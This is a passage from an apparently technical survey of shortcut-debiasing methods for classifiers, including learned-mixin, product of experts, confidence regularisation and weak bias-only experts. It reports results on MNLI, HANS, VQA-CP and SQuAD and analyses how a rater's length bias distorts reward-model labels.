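Multiplying log-probabilities by $g$ is the same as raising the probabilities to the power $g$ and rescaling. Suppose the expert gives the three labels 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A weight of 1 leaves these unchanged, which gives the ordinary product. A weight of 0.5 lowers the 0.8 to 0.59, and a weight of 2 raises it to 0.97. A weight of 0 makes the labels equally likely, which removes the expert's influence.

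On the Dependent data, the weight was 0.00 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 when it was informative. A weight above 1 makes sense for informative tokens, because the expert gives the indicated label a probability of only 0.79, while the token is right 90 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, a weight of about 1.4 would correct this. The main model no longer had to cancel the expert, and it gave the indicated label an average probability of 34.5 percent, close to the neutral 33.

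Dependent was one of three datasets that Clark and colleagues made by adding tokens to MNLI. In Indicator, the token matches the label 80 percent of the time. In Excluder, it matches only 3 percent of the time, so it nearly rules one label out. The table shows accuracy on test sets where the tokens are random. The last row gives the accuracy of a model that also trained on random tokens, which serves as a ceiling.

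| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The learned weight made almost no difference on the first two datasets, where the expert is equally reliable everywhere. On Dependent, it closed more than half the gap between the product and the ceiling.

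### When the weight falls to zero

The main model can also set the weight close to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. Nothing in the loss prevents this. For any choice of $g(x)$, the best main model is

$$p^*(c \mid x) \propto \frac{P(c \mid x)}{b(c)^{g(x)}},$$

and the combined prediction is then always $P(c \mid x)$, the true frequency of each label. A main model that ignores the expert and one that relies on it can therefore reach exactly the same loss. Xiong and colleagues note that the learned-mixin for this reason lacks the guarantee that the plain product has, namely that with a perfect expert and independent features, the ideal main model is free of the bias.

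Clark and colleagues saw the weight collapse in practice and added a penalty to the loss:

$$R = \lambda\, H(\text{softmax}(g(x) \log b)), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_j z_j \log z_j.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, so the penalty is largest when the weight is zero. If the expert's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.10 at a weight of 0, 0.64 at a weight of 1 and 0.16 at a weight of 2. The penalty keeps shrinking as the weight grows, whether or not the model should rely more on the expert. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, has to be set by hand. Clark and colleagues used values from 0.005 on two of the synthetic datasets to 2.0 on a question-answering task, and they chose these values using the test sets, which makes the results with the penalty look better than they should.

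### Results on four tasks

The same paper tested the methods on four less artificial tasks.

VQA-CP tests visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. It re-sorts an existing dataset, VQA v2, so that the usual answer to each type of question changes between training and test. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The expert's only input is the question's type, which is one of 65. HANS, the test of word overlap described earlier, uses the same five-feature expert as before.

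The other two tasks involve finding the answer to a question in a passage. Adversarial SQuAD adds a sentence to each passage that resembles the question but does not answer it, and the expert favours sentences that share distinctive words with the question. For TriviaQA-CP, Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places from the training data and then tested only on those questions, so a model that has learned never to answer with a place will fail. They did the same for questions about people. The expert's only input for this task is whether each word belongs to the name of a person, a place or something else.

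| Training | VQA-CP | HANS (BERT) | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP, places | TriviaQA-CP, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.18 | 62.40 | 42.54 | 41.23 | 39.69 |
| Reweighting | 40.06 | 69.19 | 41.55 | 40.14 | 39.96 |
| Product of experts | 39.93 | 67.92 | 47.17 | 44.42 | 40.58 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.69 | 64.00 | 42.25 | 41.15 | 41.31 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 52.05 | 66.15 | 51.84 | 47.77 | 44.37 |

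Without the penalty, the learned-mixin clearly beat the product only on VQA-CP. On Adversarial SQuAD and the questions about places, it did no better than ordinary training because the weights on the expert averaged only 0.13 and 0.25. The main model was training almost as if there were no expert. The penalty raised both averages above 5, and scores rose too. Clark and colleagues attribute such large weights to weak experts. For example, the SQuAD expert gives every word in a sentence the same score, so the main model can scale it up greatly without much harm.

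HANS is the exception, since plain reweighting beat every ensemble there. The results for each type of trap suggest that the learned-mixin's unpenalised weight had collapsed again, though the paper does not report weights for this test. When the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise but does not follow from it, BERT was right 7.9 percent of the time after ordinary training, 62.9 percent with the product and 8.3 percent with the learned-mixin. The product made BERT less accurate on entailed pairs. When the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in a different order and does follow, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 53.7 percent with the product but only to 95.6 with the learned-mixin. These figures are averages over eight runs, and Clark and colleagues still warn of high variance.

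Xiong and colleagues also found that the learned-mixin scored lower than the product on HANS, 65.5 percent to 68.1 over five runs. It also scored lower on the symmetric version of FEVER, where the claim alone doesn't help predict the label, 59.8 to 62.0. They took the strength of their penalty from earlier work. Calibrating the expert improved the product's score on HANS but lowered the learned-mixin's to 62.7.

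A learned weight helps when the expert's reliability varies between inputs and the main model can detect that variation. This is true by design in Dependent and probably true across VQA questions. Elsewhere, most of the benefit comes from the penalty, which forces the main model to use the expert more.

### How much of the VQA-CP gain is real

The learned-mixin's best result is on VQA-CP, a test with known flaws. Teney and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that answers that are common for a type of question in training are generally rare in the test. They wrote a program that ignores the image and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got 83 percent of yes/no questions and 49 percent of number questions right, compared with 73 and 31 percent for the learned-mixin with the penalty.

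Questions with more varied answers are harder to answer by exploiting biases. The learned-mixin scored 45.6 percent on these without the penalty and 47.0 with it. Teney and colleagues got 44.0 percent from their own untreated model, and *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering* (Si, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists 46.1 for an untreated model. The improvement on these questions is therefore at most three points, and nearly all of the 13-point overall gain came from yes/no and number questions.

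Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, tested the method without inverting the answer distribution. They used questions from another dataset, GQA, whose correct answer is rare for that kind of question, such as a blue rose. The untreated model got 42.1 percent of these right. The product-of-experts model got 30.8 percent, and the learned-mixin, which did better here without the penalty, got 32.2 percent. Accuracy on common answers also fell, from 49.1 to 35.9 percent with the learned-mixin. The gap between common and rare answers shrank only because accuracy on common answers fell more.

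An expert that captures only the question type also leaves other shortcuts in place. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced nine test sets, each aimed at a different shortcut, such as a keyword in the question or an object in the image. The learned-mixin with the penalty beat ordinary training on only a few of them.

### Poor experts and overconfident ones

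The learned weight can at least protect the main model from a bad expert. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) studied question answering where the answer tends to be close to a word that also appears in the question. In one experiment, they trained BERT only on examples where the answer comes after the nearest such word, and used a simple rule as the expert. As printed in the paper, the rule marks words just *before* a shared word, which is the wrong side for these examples.

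Ordinary training had an F1 score of 71.6 on answers directly before a shared word. The product with this rule fell to 25.2, as one would expect if the main model had learned to cancel the rule by avoiding the positions it marked. The learned-mixin scored 72.4, about the same as ordinary training. With a better expert, a trained model that saw only which words were shared, the product reached 81.4 and the learned-mixin 82.7. So most of the learned-mixin's advantage with the rule came from being able to switch off a harmful expert.

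It has less protection against an expert that gives a label a probability of 1, because the logarithm of the other labels' probabilities is then minus infinity, and multiplying that by a positive weight changes nothing. *Think Twice* (2023) reported a version of this problem with question-answering experts that gave a probability of 1.0 to most of the examples they marked as biased. It scaled the experts' scores down to at most 0.8, a limit chosen for the best accuracy on ordinary data.

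### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Like the product, the learned-mixin usually loses some accuracy on ordinary test data, because the shortcut still works there. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, the learned-mixin with the penalty lowered the F1 score on ordinary SQuAD from 80.6 to 75.9. An older type of NLI model lost four points on MNLI, while BERT lost 0.3.

On VQA v2, the penalty causes almost all of the learned-mixin's loss of accuracy. Teney and colleagues report 63.3 percent accuracy without the penalty, about the same as for the untreated model, and 56.4 percent with it. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 81.2 to 65.1 percent. A stronger main model lost much less. When Si, Liu and colleagues applied the penalised version to LXMERT, which was pretrained on images and text together, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on VQA v2 and rose by 16 points on VQA-CP.

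Clark and colleagues suggest a second cause. The main model gets little gradient from examples the expert already predicts well, which amounts to training on less data. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) traced the product's loss of accuracy on MNLI largely to such examples. It also found that adding the expert back at test time restored ordinary accuracy but returned the model to its original poor performance on HANS. That result fits the first explanation at least as well, since a simple word-overlap classifier could supply what the main model lacked.

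### Lowering confidence instead

Utama and colleagues propose a way to keep training on every example, which they call confidence regularisation:

1. Train a teacher, a copy of the main model, on the labels in the ordinary way.
2. For each training example, find the probability $\beta$ that the bias-only model gives to the example's label.
3. Raise the teacher's probabilities to the power $1 - \beta$ and rescale them to sum to one.
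4. Train the main model to predict these softened probabilities instead of the original labels.

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to entailment and 0.05 to each of the other two labels. If the bias-only model assigns entailment 0.8, the target for entailment drops to 0.47. If the bias-only model assigns it only 0.1, the target drops only slightly, to 0.87. In both cases entailment remains the most likely label, so training never pushes the main model toward a different answer from the teacher's, whereas a product of experts can.

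The table gives averages over five runs with BERT. The model is trained on question pairs from Quora and tested on PAWS, where it has to predict whether two questions with nearly the same words mean the same thing.

| Training | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, symmetric | PAWS, same meaning | PAWS, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.1 | 85.8 | 57.9 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 64.9 | 83.1 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
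| Product of experts | 69.2 | 83.3 | 61.7 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 86.4 | 60.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularisation matched product-of-experts training on HANS, without the latter's loss of 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. About half of the HANS gain may have little to do with the bias-only model, since training on the teacher's unscaled probabilities alone raised accuracy to 64.4 percent. On the hard MNLI examples, confidence regularisation scored 78.3 percent, compared with 79.8 for product-of-experts training and 76.8 for ordinary training.

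On PAWS it recovered far less of the accuracy on pairs with different meanings. The bias-only model could correctly classify almost 80 percent of the Quora training pairs from word overlap, and it was right with a confidence above 0.8 on 53 percent of all pairs, compared with 12 percent on MNLI. Because so many of its predictions were confident, most of the softened targets were close to uniform and gave the main model little training signal.

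The method also depends on the labels being right. If a supervisor's bias led it to choose the wrong answer and the teacher learned to do the same, softening makes the main model less confident in that answer, but the model still ranks it first.

### What the weight could mean for a supervisor

The learned-mixin was designed for shortcuts that work on some inputs and not others, and a supervisor's bias may well vary in the same way. A rater might judge short factual answers on their merits but judge by length when an answer is too technical to check. If the bias-only model had the same weight on every question, a student that could recognise technical questions might learn to cancel its effect on the factual ones. With a learned weight, $g(x)$ could be high on technical questions and near zero elsewhere, and a developer could use it as an estimate of where the rater's bias is active. *Challenges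 in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) already applies the learned-mixin and its penalty to toxicity labels, which record people's judgments.

Some evidence supports reading the weight this way. The weight separated the two groups almost perfectly on the Dependent data, and on VQA-CP it had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the expert's likely accuracy. It was 5.61 for the question "How many animals?", where the usual answer, 2, was correct, and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer was 17.

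But these weights estimate where the expert predicts the *label*, not where the label is wrong. As in the earlier example of two sets of comparisons, length can predict the labels equally well whether the longer answers are better or the rater merely prefers them. If length is the only information available, the weight would be the same in both cases.

The training objective makes the weight even harder to interpret. Without the penalty, a weight near zero can mean either that the bias is absent or that the student has absorbed it. With the penalty, the weight can be high even where the expert is wrong. For a question about the colour of a purple tennis court, the expert's first choice was white, yet the penalty raised the weight from 0.11 to 2.34. The weight is also always positive, so it cannot represent a rater who favours long answers on some questions and short ones on others, unless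 the expert's features distinguish the two kinds of question. To find out whether a high weight marks real errors, a developer would need correct labels for some questions with high weights and some with low weights.

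## Bias-only models when nobody has named the bias

To build each expert described so far, someone had to know the shortcut and choose features that captured it. In 2020, three research groups tried to build experts without that knowledge. They all assumed that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, so a model that can learn only a little will mostly learn shortcuts. When such a model is confident but disagrees with the label, it has probably followed a shortcut that fails on that example, and the main model can learn from it.

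Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested the assumption by planting a shortcut. They added a code for one of the three labels to 30 percent of the MNLI hypotheses and varied how often the code was correct, from 60 to 90 percent. Early in training, BERT was right on all test examples with a correct code and on almost none with an incorrect one.

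### Few parameters

Sanh and colleagues limited the bias-only model by making it small. They fine-tuned TinyBERT, a language model with two layers and 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI, without specifying any shortcut. Then they froze TinyBERT and trained the much larger BERT-base in a product of experts with it.

To find out what TinyBERT had learned, they sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction in 46 percent of them, and nearly all of these (43 percent of the total) had a negation in the hypothesis. In one, the premise is that a man named Jon is standing in silence, and the hypothesis is that he didn't say anything. TinyBERT had predicted entailment in another 51 percent, and in most of these (again 43 percent of the total) the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words.

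The two best-known MNLI shortcuts therefore fit 86 percent of the mistakes. The figure for word overlap is harder to interpret, because many pairs that TinyBERT gets right must also share five words. Sorting mistakes by known shortcuts can't reveal unknown ones, though the researchers noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led to a prediction of contradiction.

The main model learns little from examples that TinyBERT gets confidently right and most from examples that TinyBERT gets confidently wrong, as it would with any other expert in the product. Sanh and colleagues add that when TinyBERT is undecided, the example has the same effect as in ordinary training.

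The table shows their accuracy, averaged over six runs. The last row is for training that adds the main model's ordinary loss to the product's loss, with a weight of 0.3.

| Model | MNLI | MNLI, hard | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9 | 46.7 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5 | 77.0 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| BERT-base, product with TinyBERT | 81.4 | 76.5 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
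| BERT-base, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 77.6 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs more than doubled, but the main model also began to label many entailed pairs as non-entailed. Over both halves of HANS, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.8 percent, about as much as with an expert designed for word overlap. Product-of-experts training did not help on the hard MNLI examples, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, even though many of TinyBERT's confident mistakes involved negation.

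The gain was smaller in question answering. On Adversarial SQuAD, the F1 score rose only from 54.0 to 54.9, while the score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 88.7 to 83.1. Adding the ordinary loss improved both scores, to 56.8 and 86.5. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT had learned something useful about this task, so removing everything it had learned hurt performance.

They also repeated He and colleagues' test with a planted label, which they call a "cheating feature", and trained both models on 20,000 MNLI examples that contained it. Once the planted label was correct in at least 60 percent of the examples, accuracy fell faster under ordinary training than under product-of-experts training. As the share of correct labels approached 100 percent and the counterexamples ran out, product-of-experts training failed too. TinyBERT's accuracy reached 0 percent when the share was 90 percent.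 According to the paper, the planted labels in the test set were random, but they were probably always wrong, because a model that followed random labels would be right about a third of the time.

### When the expert is too good

A larger expert learns more of the task along with the shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues measured the effect with experts of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the expert grew, the main model improved on HANS up to a point, while its accuracy on MNLI fell slowly at first and then steeply. With the largest expert, the main model correctly classified 97 percent of the non-entailed HANS pairs, 3 percent of the entailed ones and 28 percent of MNLI. A model that labeled every pair non-entailed would do about as well on HANS, and random guessing would do better on MNLI.

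An expert that predicts the correct answers well leaves the main model little to learn. If the expert is also overconfident, the main model learns the opposite of the task, because it has to correct for the excess confidence. Suppose an expert gives every answer a confidence of 99 percent but is right on only 80 percent of the training pairs. With two possible labels and no other evidence to use, the main model learns to give the expert's answer a probability of about 4 percent, so its own prediction is wrong on every pair that the expert got right. If an overconfident expert uses only word overlap, the main model instead learns to favor the opposite of the answer that word overlap suggests.

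### Few training examples

Utama and colleagues limited the expert's data instead of its size. Their expert is a copy of the main model, BERT-base, trained for three epochs on 2,000 random MNLI examples. It then makes predictions for the rest of the training set, which it has not seen and so cannot have memorised.

A rule that uses only training data sets the number of examples and epochs. The bias-only model should be right on about 60 to 70 percent of the unseen examples, and more than 90 percent of its predictions should have a confidence above 0.9. One epoch on 5,000 examples produced a model that mostly gave its chosen label a probability of around 0.4, which is too close to guessing to have much effect in a product of experts. For Quora question pairs, an easier task, 500 examples and four epochs were enough.

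This expert is, by design, far more confident than accurate. By the calculation above, that should push the main model against the expert's answers. Utama and colleagues instead attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to the expert picking up several shortcuts at once, so that more training examples lose their influence. Their remedy, annealing, raises the expert's probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training, then rescales them. When they let the power fall to 0, which turns the last steps into ordinary training, the main model went back to using the shortcuts.

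The table compares this expert with one built for word overlap. The Quora and PAWS columns show F1 scores, for pairs with the same meaning and with different meanings respectively.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Quora, same meaning | PAWS, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 17.6 |
| Product, word-overlap expert | 82.9 | 67.9 | 84.3 | 61.2 |
| Product, expert with few examples | 80.7 | 68.5 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
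| The same with annealing | 81.9 | 66.8 | 80.7 | 59.8 |

The unnamed-bias expert works about as well as the word-overlap expert on tests where the shortcut fails, but it lowers ordinary accuracy more. Its benefits may also extend more broadly. With confidence regularisation in place of the product, it improved accuracy on four other NLI datasets by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the word-overlap expert.

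Over ten training runs, the small-data model was consistently better on examples that a known shortcut solves than on others. For word overlap, it was right on 79 to 85 percent of the examples the shortcut solves and 56 to 59 percent of the rest. Even 56 percent is well above chance with three labels, so the model had learned either some of the task or other shortcuts that work where word overlap fails. One run failed and the model only guessed, which a developer would easily notice.

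### A small partner trained alongside

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, first tried a frozen small model as the expert in their earlier method. The results were always poor and sometimes close to chance, probably because the small model had learned far more than the bias. They therefore trained a small and a large model together, with the loss

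$$L = L_{\text{both models combined}} + 0.2\, L_{\text{small model alone}}.$$

Either model could learn a simple pattern, but the second loss term falls only if the small model learns it, so simple patterns tend to end up in the small model. The large model learns the patterns that are too complex for the small one.

To keep the two models from learning the same thing, the method fits a small classifier to each model's output, so that each classifier predicts the label as well as it can alone, and then multiplies the predictions. If both models use the same evidence, the product counts it twice and becomes overconfident, so training pushes one of them to stop using it. This encourages the independence that was only assumed in the product's original derivation.

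| Test | Ordinary training | Small partner | Expert for a known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 57.7 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| MNLI, hard | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| HANS | 61.0 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| Animals on misleading backgrounds | 78.4 | 80.0 | 87.7 |

The method improved every score without knowledge of the bias, but its gain on the animal photographs was less than a fifth of the gain from a known-bias expert. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell by only one point. The VQA-CP score includes a step that uses the small model at test time to rule out nearly impossible answers, since a model can legitimately use the fact that "How many" calls for a number. Without that step, the score is 66.1. The independence device mattered a great deal on VQA-CP, added 0.3 points or less on the two NLI tests, and lowered the score on the photographs by a point.

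The way in which the partner model is weak matters. A model that largely ignores word order worked for NLI, but Clark and colleagues got no improvement when they used the lower layers of BERT as the partner. Pairing two models of equal size often gave worse results than ordinary training. The researchers also used examples on which the known shortcuts fail to help choose the weight of 0.2. A developer who does not know the shortcut has no such examples, although the same weight worked on every task.

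### One expert per label

TinyBERT's mistakes are an imperfect guide partly because it has to choose among three labels. A pair with no negation and little word overlap has neither of the usual signs of contradiction or entailment, so a model can arrive at "neutral" by elimination. The product then treats that pair as one that a shortcut solves. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, found that models trained to choose among all the labels learned the shortcuts more slowly than models trained on yes-or-no questions, and became more confident on the counterexamples. Their method has four steps:

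1. Train a TinyBERT on all three labels, and record the probability $q$ that it gives to each example's correct label.
2. Train one further TinyBERT for each label, the "bias experts", to answer a yes-or-no question such as "entailment or not?".
3. In that training, weight examples that have the expert's label by $q^{\alpha}$ and all others by $(1-q)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 0.2$ for MNLI. Each expert then concentrates on the shortcuts for its own label.
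4. Combine the three experts' outputs with a softmax, and use the result as the frozen expert in a product, plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss.

The weighting addresses a problem that *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) found in image classifiers, where a biased model didn't fully learn the bias even when counterexamples made up only 1 percent of the training data.

Jeon and colleagues' main model scored 72.6 percent on HANS and 82.7 percent on MNLI, compared with 67.9 and 83.3 for Sanh and colleagues' version with the ordinary loss. When they stopped training the bias experts earlier, the main model scored 71.0 on HANS and 83.3 on MNLI. The HANS score was 70.0 without the weighting, 68.5 with the weighting but ordinary three-label experts, and 67.9 with ordinary experts and no weighting. Most of the improvement was on non-entailed pairs with reordered words,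 where accuracy rose from 66.0 to 83.7 percent. Accuracy was still only 26.4 percent on pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise.

### Do models really learn shortcuts first?

All these methods fail if the bias is harder to learn than the task. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when that happens. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A candidate model costs

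$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and the true rule takes 5,000, but the shortcut costs 0.4 bits more per example. The shortcut is then cheaper up to 10,000 examples, and the true rule is cheaper after that. This supports the use of an expert trained on very little data.

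The same formula gives a case where such an expert would fail. Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was a simple shortcut. Watermarks were also misleading, but a network could use them only by memorising many patterns. The theory predicts that networks learn colour first, then shape, then watermarks, and the experiments showed the same order. A weak learner would therefore expose the colour shortcut but miss the watermarks, which the main model could then learn.

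The order can also depend on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the activation function affected which part of an image small networks relied on more, although with enough training they mostly returned to the simpler part.

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained very small transformers and found the pattern that the method needs. The task was to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, and the shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut was right in 90 percent of training examples, one-layer models almost always stayed with it. A two-layer model reached perfect accuracy on the counterexamples in 23 of 30 runs, without product-of-experts training. They suggest that once the shortcut has brought the loss on most examples close to zero, the counterexamples dominate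 the gradient. A product of experts creates the same effect from the start of training.

For large language models, the evidence is less direct: it shows that they use shortcuts too, but not that they learn them before they learn the task. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that they rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject matter. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), models with 1 billion parameters were no more robust to spurious correlations than models with 100 million. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on data where a spurious feature was rare or common, and found that performance often, but not always, fell when the feature was common.

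*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the order. The researchers trained a small language model briefly on mathematics problems, picked out the examples on which its loss stayed high, and gave larger models more of these examples. Models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters improved by up to 18 percent in relative terms. The examples a small model learns slowly can therefore guide the training of a larger one. But a problem can be slow to learn simply because it is hard, so the result does not show that the small model relied on shortcuts for the other problems.

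Better pretraining could also undermine the method. A model that has already learned most of a task may need only a few examples to do it well. A copy trained on 2,000 examples would then be accurate enough to push the main model away from correct answers.

### The labels have to be right

The other assumption is that the labels are correct. A weak learner's mistakes are identified only by comparing its predictions with the labels, so if the label is wrong and the weak learner is right, product-of-experts training pushes the main model hard towards the wrong answer. Sanh and colleagues found that TinyBERT's most confident mistakes on MNLI fall among the examples that stay hard to learn throughout training, a group known to include many mislabelled examples.

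Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested how wrong labels affect three methods that emphasise examples a biased model gets wrong in image classification. As they randomly changed a larger share of the labels, all three methods did worse than ordinary training, because mislabelled images and real counterexamples received similar scores. Wrong labels can easily outnumber counterexamples. A set of 10,000 images of ten digits, with 1 percent counterexamples and random labels on 10 percent, has about 100 counterexamples and 900 wrong labels.

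Removing suspicious labels first did not solve the problem, because it also removed counterexamples. Ahn and Yun select examples on which the biased model is uncertain, a criterion that does not depend on the label, and then apply a noise-robust method. On coloured digits with the proportions above, this raised accuracy from 39.2 to 91.8 percent.

However, the wrong labels in these experiments were random. If a supervisor's mistakes follow the shortcut, the biased model predicts the wrong labels with high confidence, so neither its mistakes nor its uncertainty would identify them.

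## What changes when the labels themselves are wrong

With a fallible supervisor, unlike in NLI, the student has to end up disagreeing with some of the labels it trains on.

Suppose a rater compares answer A, which is longer, with answer B, which is better. The rater's sense of quality favours B by 4 to 1, and their preference for length favours A by 9 to 1. If the two influences add on the log-odds scale, their odds multiply, so the odds of picking A are 9 to 4. The rater picks A with probability 9/13, or 69 percent, and a student trained on many such choices learns to pick A too.

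Now add a length expert that gives the longer answer odds of exactly 9 to 1. The student learns the residual:

$$\log\frac{9}{4} - \log 9 = -\log 4.$$

Used alone, the student gives A a probability of 0.2, which is the rater's judgment of quality with the effect of length removed. This result depends on three conditions:

1. The error adds to the log-odds of the label, by the same amount whichever answer is better.
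2. The bias-only model captures the whole of that amount.
3. The bias-only model captures nothing of the truth.

### Why the length expert learns too little

The developer does not know the 9 to 1 figure and would normally estimate it by training the expert to predict the rater's choices from length alone. Suppose quality favours the longer answer in half the pairs and the shorter one in the other half, always by 4 to 1.

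| Better answer | Odds that the rater picks the longer answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 36 to 1 | 0.973 |
| The shorter one | 9 to 4 | 0.692 |
| Average over all pairs | About 5 to 1 | 0.833 |

The expert's only input is length, so it learns the average odds, about 5 to 1. The student has to account for the rest, so it keeps a length bias of 9/5, or about 1.8 to 1. In the original pair, it gives A a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.2. It still picks B, but it would pick the longer answer in any pair where quality favours the shorter one by less than 1.8 to 1.

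More data would not help, because the gap comes from averaging probabilities instead of log-odds. When quality also favours the longer answer, the rater is almost certain to choose it anyway, so length can raise the probability only slightly. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an extreme example from medical trials. A treatment multiplies every patient's odds of some outcome by 10, but another characteristic, unrelated to who gets the treatment, makes the outcome nearly certain or nearly impossible for most patients. Comparing the treated and untreated groups as a whole gives an odds ratio of only about 1.6. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives a milder example, in which ignoring a characteristic that half the patients have lowers the odds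 ratio from 5 to 4.1.

The expert therefore misses more of the bias when quality has a stronger effect on the rater. If quality favoured one answer by 99 to 1, the longer answer would win only 54 percent of the time. The expert would learn odds of 1.2 to 1, leaving the student with a length bias of 7.6 to 1. This remaining bias would not change the student's choice on such clear pairs, but it would decide many pairs that are close in quality. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), noncollapsibility can shrink an effect but never reverse it, so on its own it leaves some length bias in the student and cannot create a bias against length.

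Clark and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the biased features and the rest of the input are independent given the label. That can be reasonable in NLI, where annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. When a rater compares two answers, however, their quality and length come first, and both influence the label. Even if quality and length are unrelated across all pairs, they become related once the label is known. The winner is the better answer 58 percent of the time when it is longer, but 92 percent of the time when it is shorter, because a shorter answer has to overcome the rater's preference for length.

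Calibration, which helped in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, does not fix this. The expert that learned 5 to 1 is already perfectly calibrated, since it gives the longer answer a probability of 0.83 and the longer answer wins 83 percent of the time. The exact expert would assign 0.9 and look overconfident against the rater's labels, so calibrating it to those labels would bring back the error.

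### Training the expert and the student together

If the developer trains both models on the combined prediction, the student can account for quality while the expert is still learning about length. The expert then no longer has to average over pairs of different quality, and the best combined prediction includes the full 9-to-1 effect of length.

Some end-to-end training works differently. In the version by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the bias-only model has its own loss and still predicts the labels from the bias alone, so in the rater example it would learn the same 5 to 1. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) instead train a reward model and a length expert jointly by maximising the likelihood of their combined prediction.

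However, joint training only determines the sum of the two models' log-odds. An expert that favours length by 9 to 1, paired with an unbiased student, fits the labels exactly as well as an expert and a student that each favour length by 3 to 1. Getting the expert to learn the length effect therefore requires other measures. Shen and colleagues use a smaller model for the expert (560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the reward model) and give it a higher learning rate, so that it learns simple patterns first. They also add random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the text. These measures make the expert more likely to learn the length effect, but it may still miss part of that effect or learn something about quality.

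A developer who can find pairs of answers of equal quality can use a more direct method and train the expert on those pairs. Only length influences the rater's choice between such answers, so the rater picks the longer one 90 percent of the time and the expert learns odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the longer answer.

### When longer answers really are better

So far, quality has been unrelated to length. If longer answers tend to be better, an expert trained on the labels also learns some real information about quality, which violates the third condition. The table uses the same rater and varies only how often the longer answer is better.

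| Longer answer is better | Odds the expert learns | Length bias left in the student |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of the time | 5.0 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 for longer answers |
| 74 percent | 9.0 to 1 | None |
| 90 percent | 17.2 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 against longer answers |

At 74 percent, the two errors happen to cancel. Above that, the student penalises length, and it would do so even if the rater had no length bias. If the longer answer were better 80 percent of the time, an unbiased rater would pick it in 68 percent of pairs. The expert would treat this as a bias of 2.1 to 1, and the student would learn to favour shorter answers by the same amount.

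As with the two sets of 1,000 comparisons earlier, the rater's labels cannot show a developer which row applies.

### Errors that reverse the label

The rater's error is one-sided in that it always pushes the label towards the longer answer. A label-flipping error instead reverses the correct label, whatever that is. Burns and colleagues created one by flipping the labels of the longest prompts.

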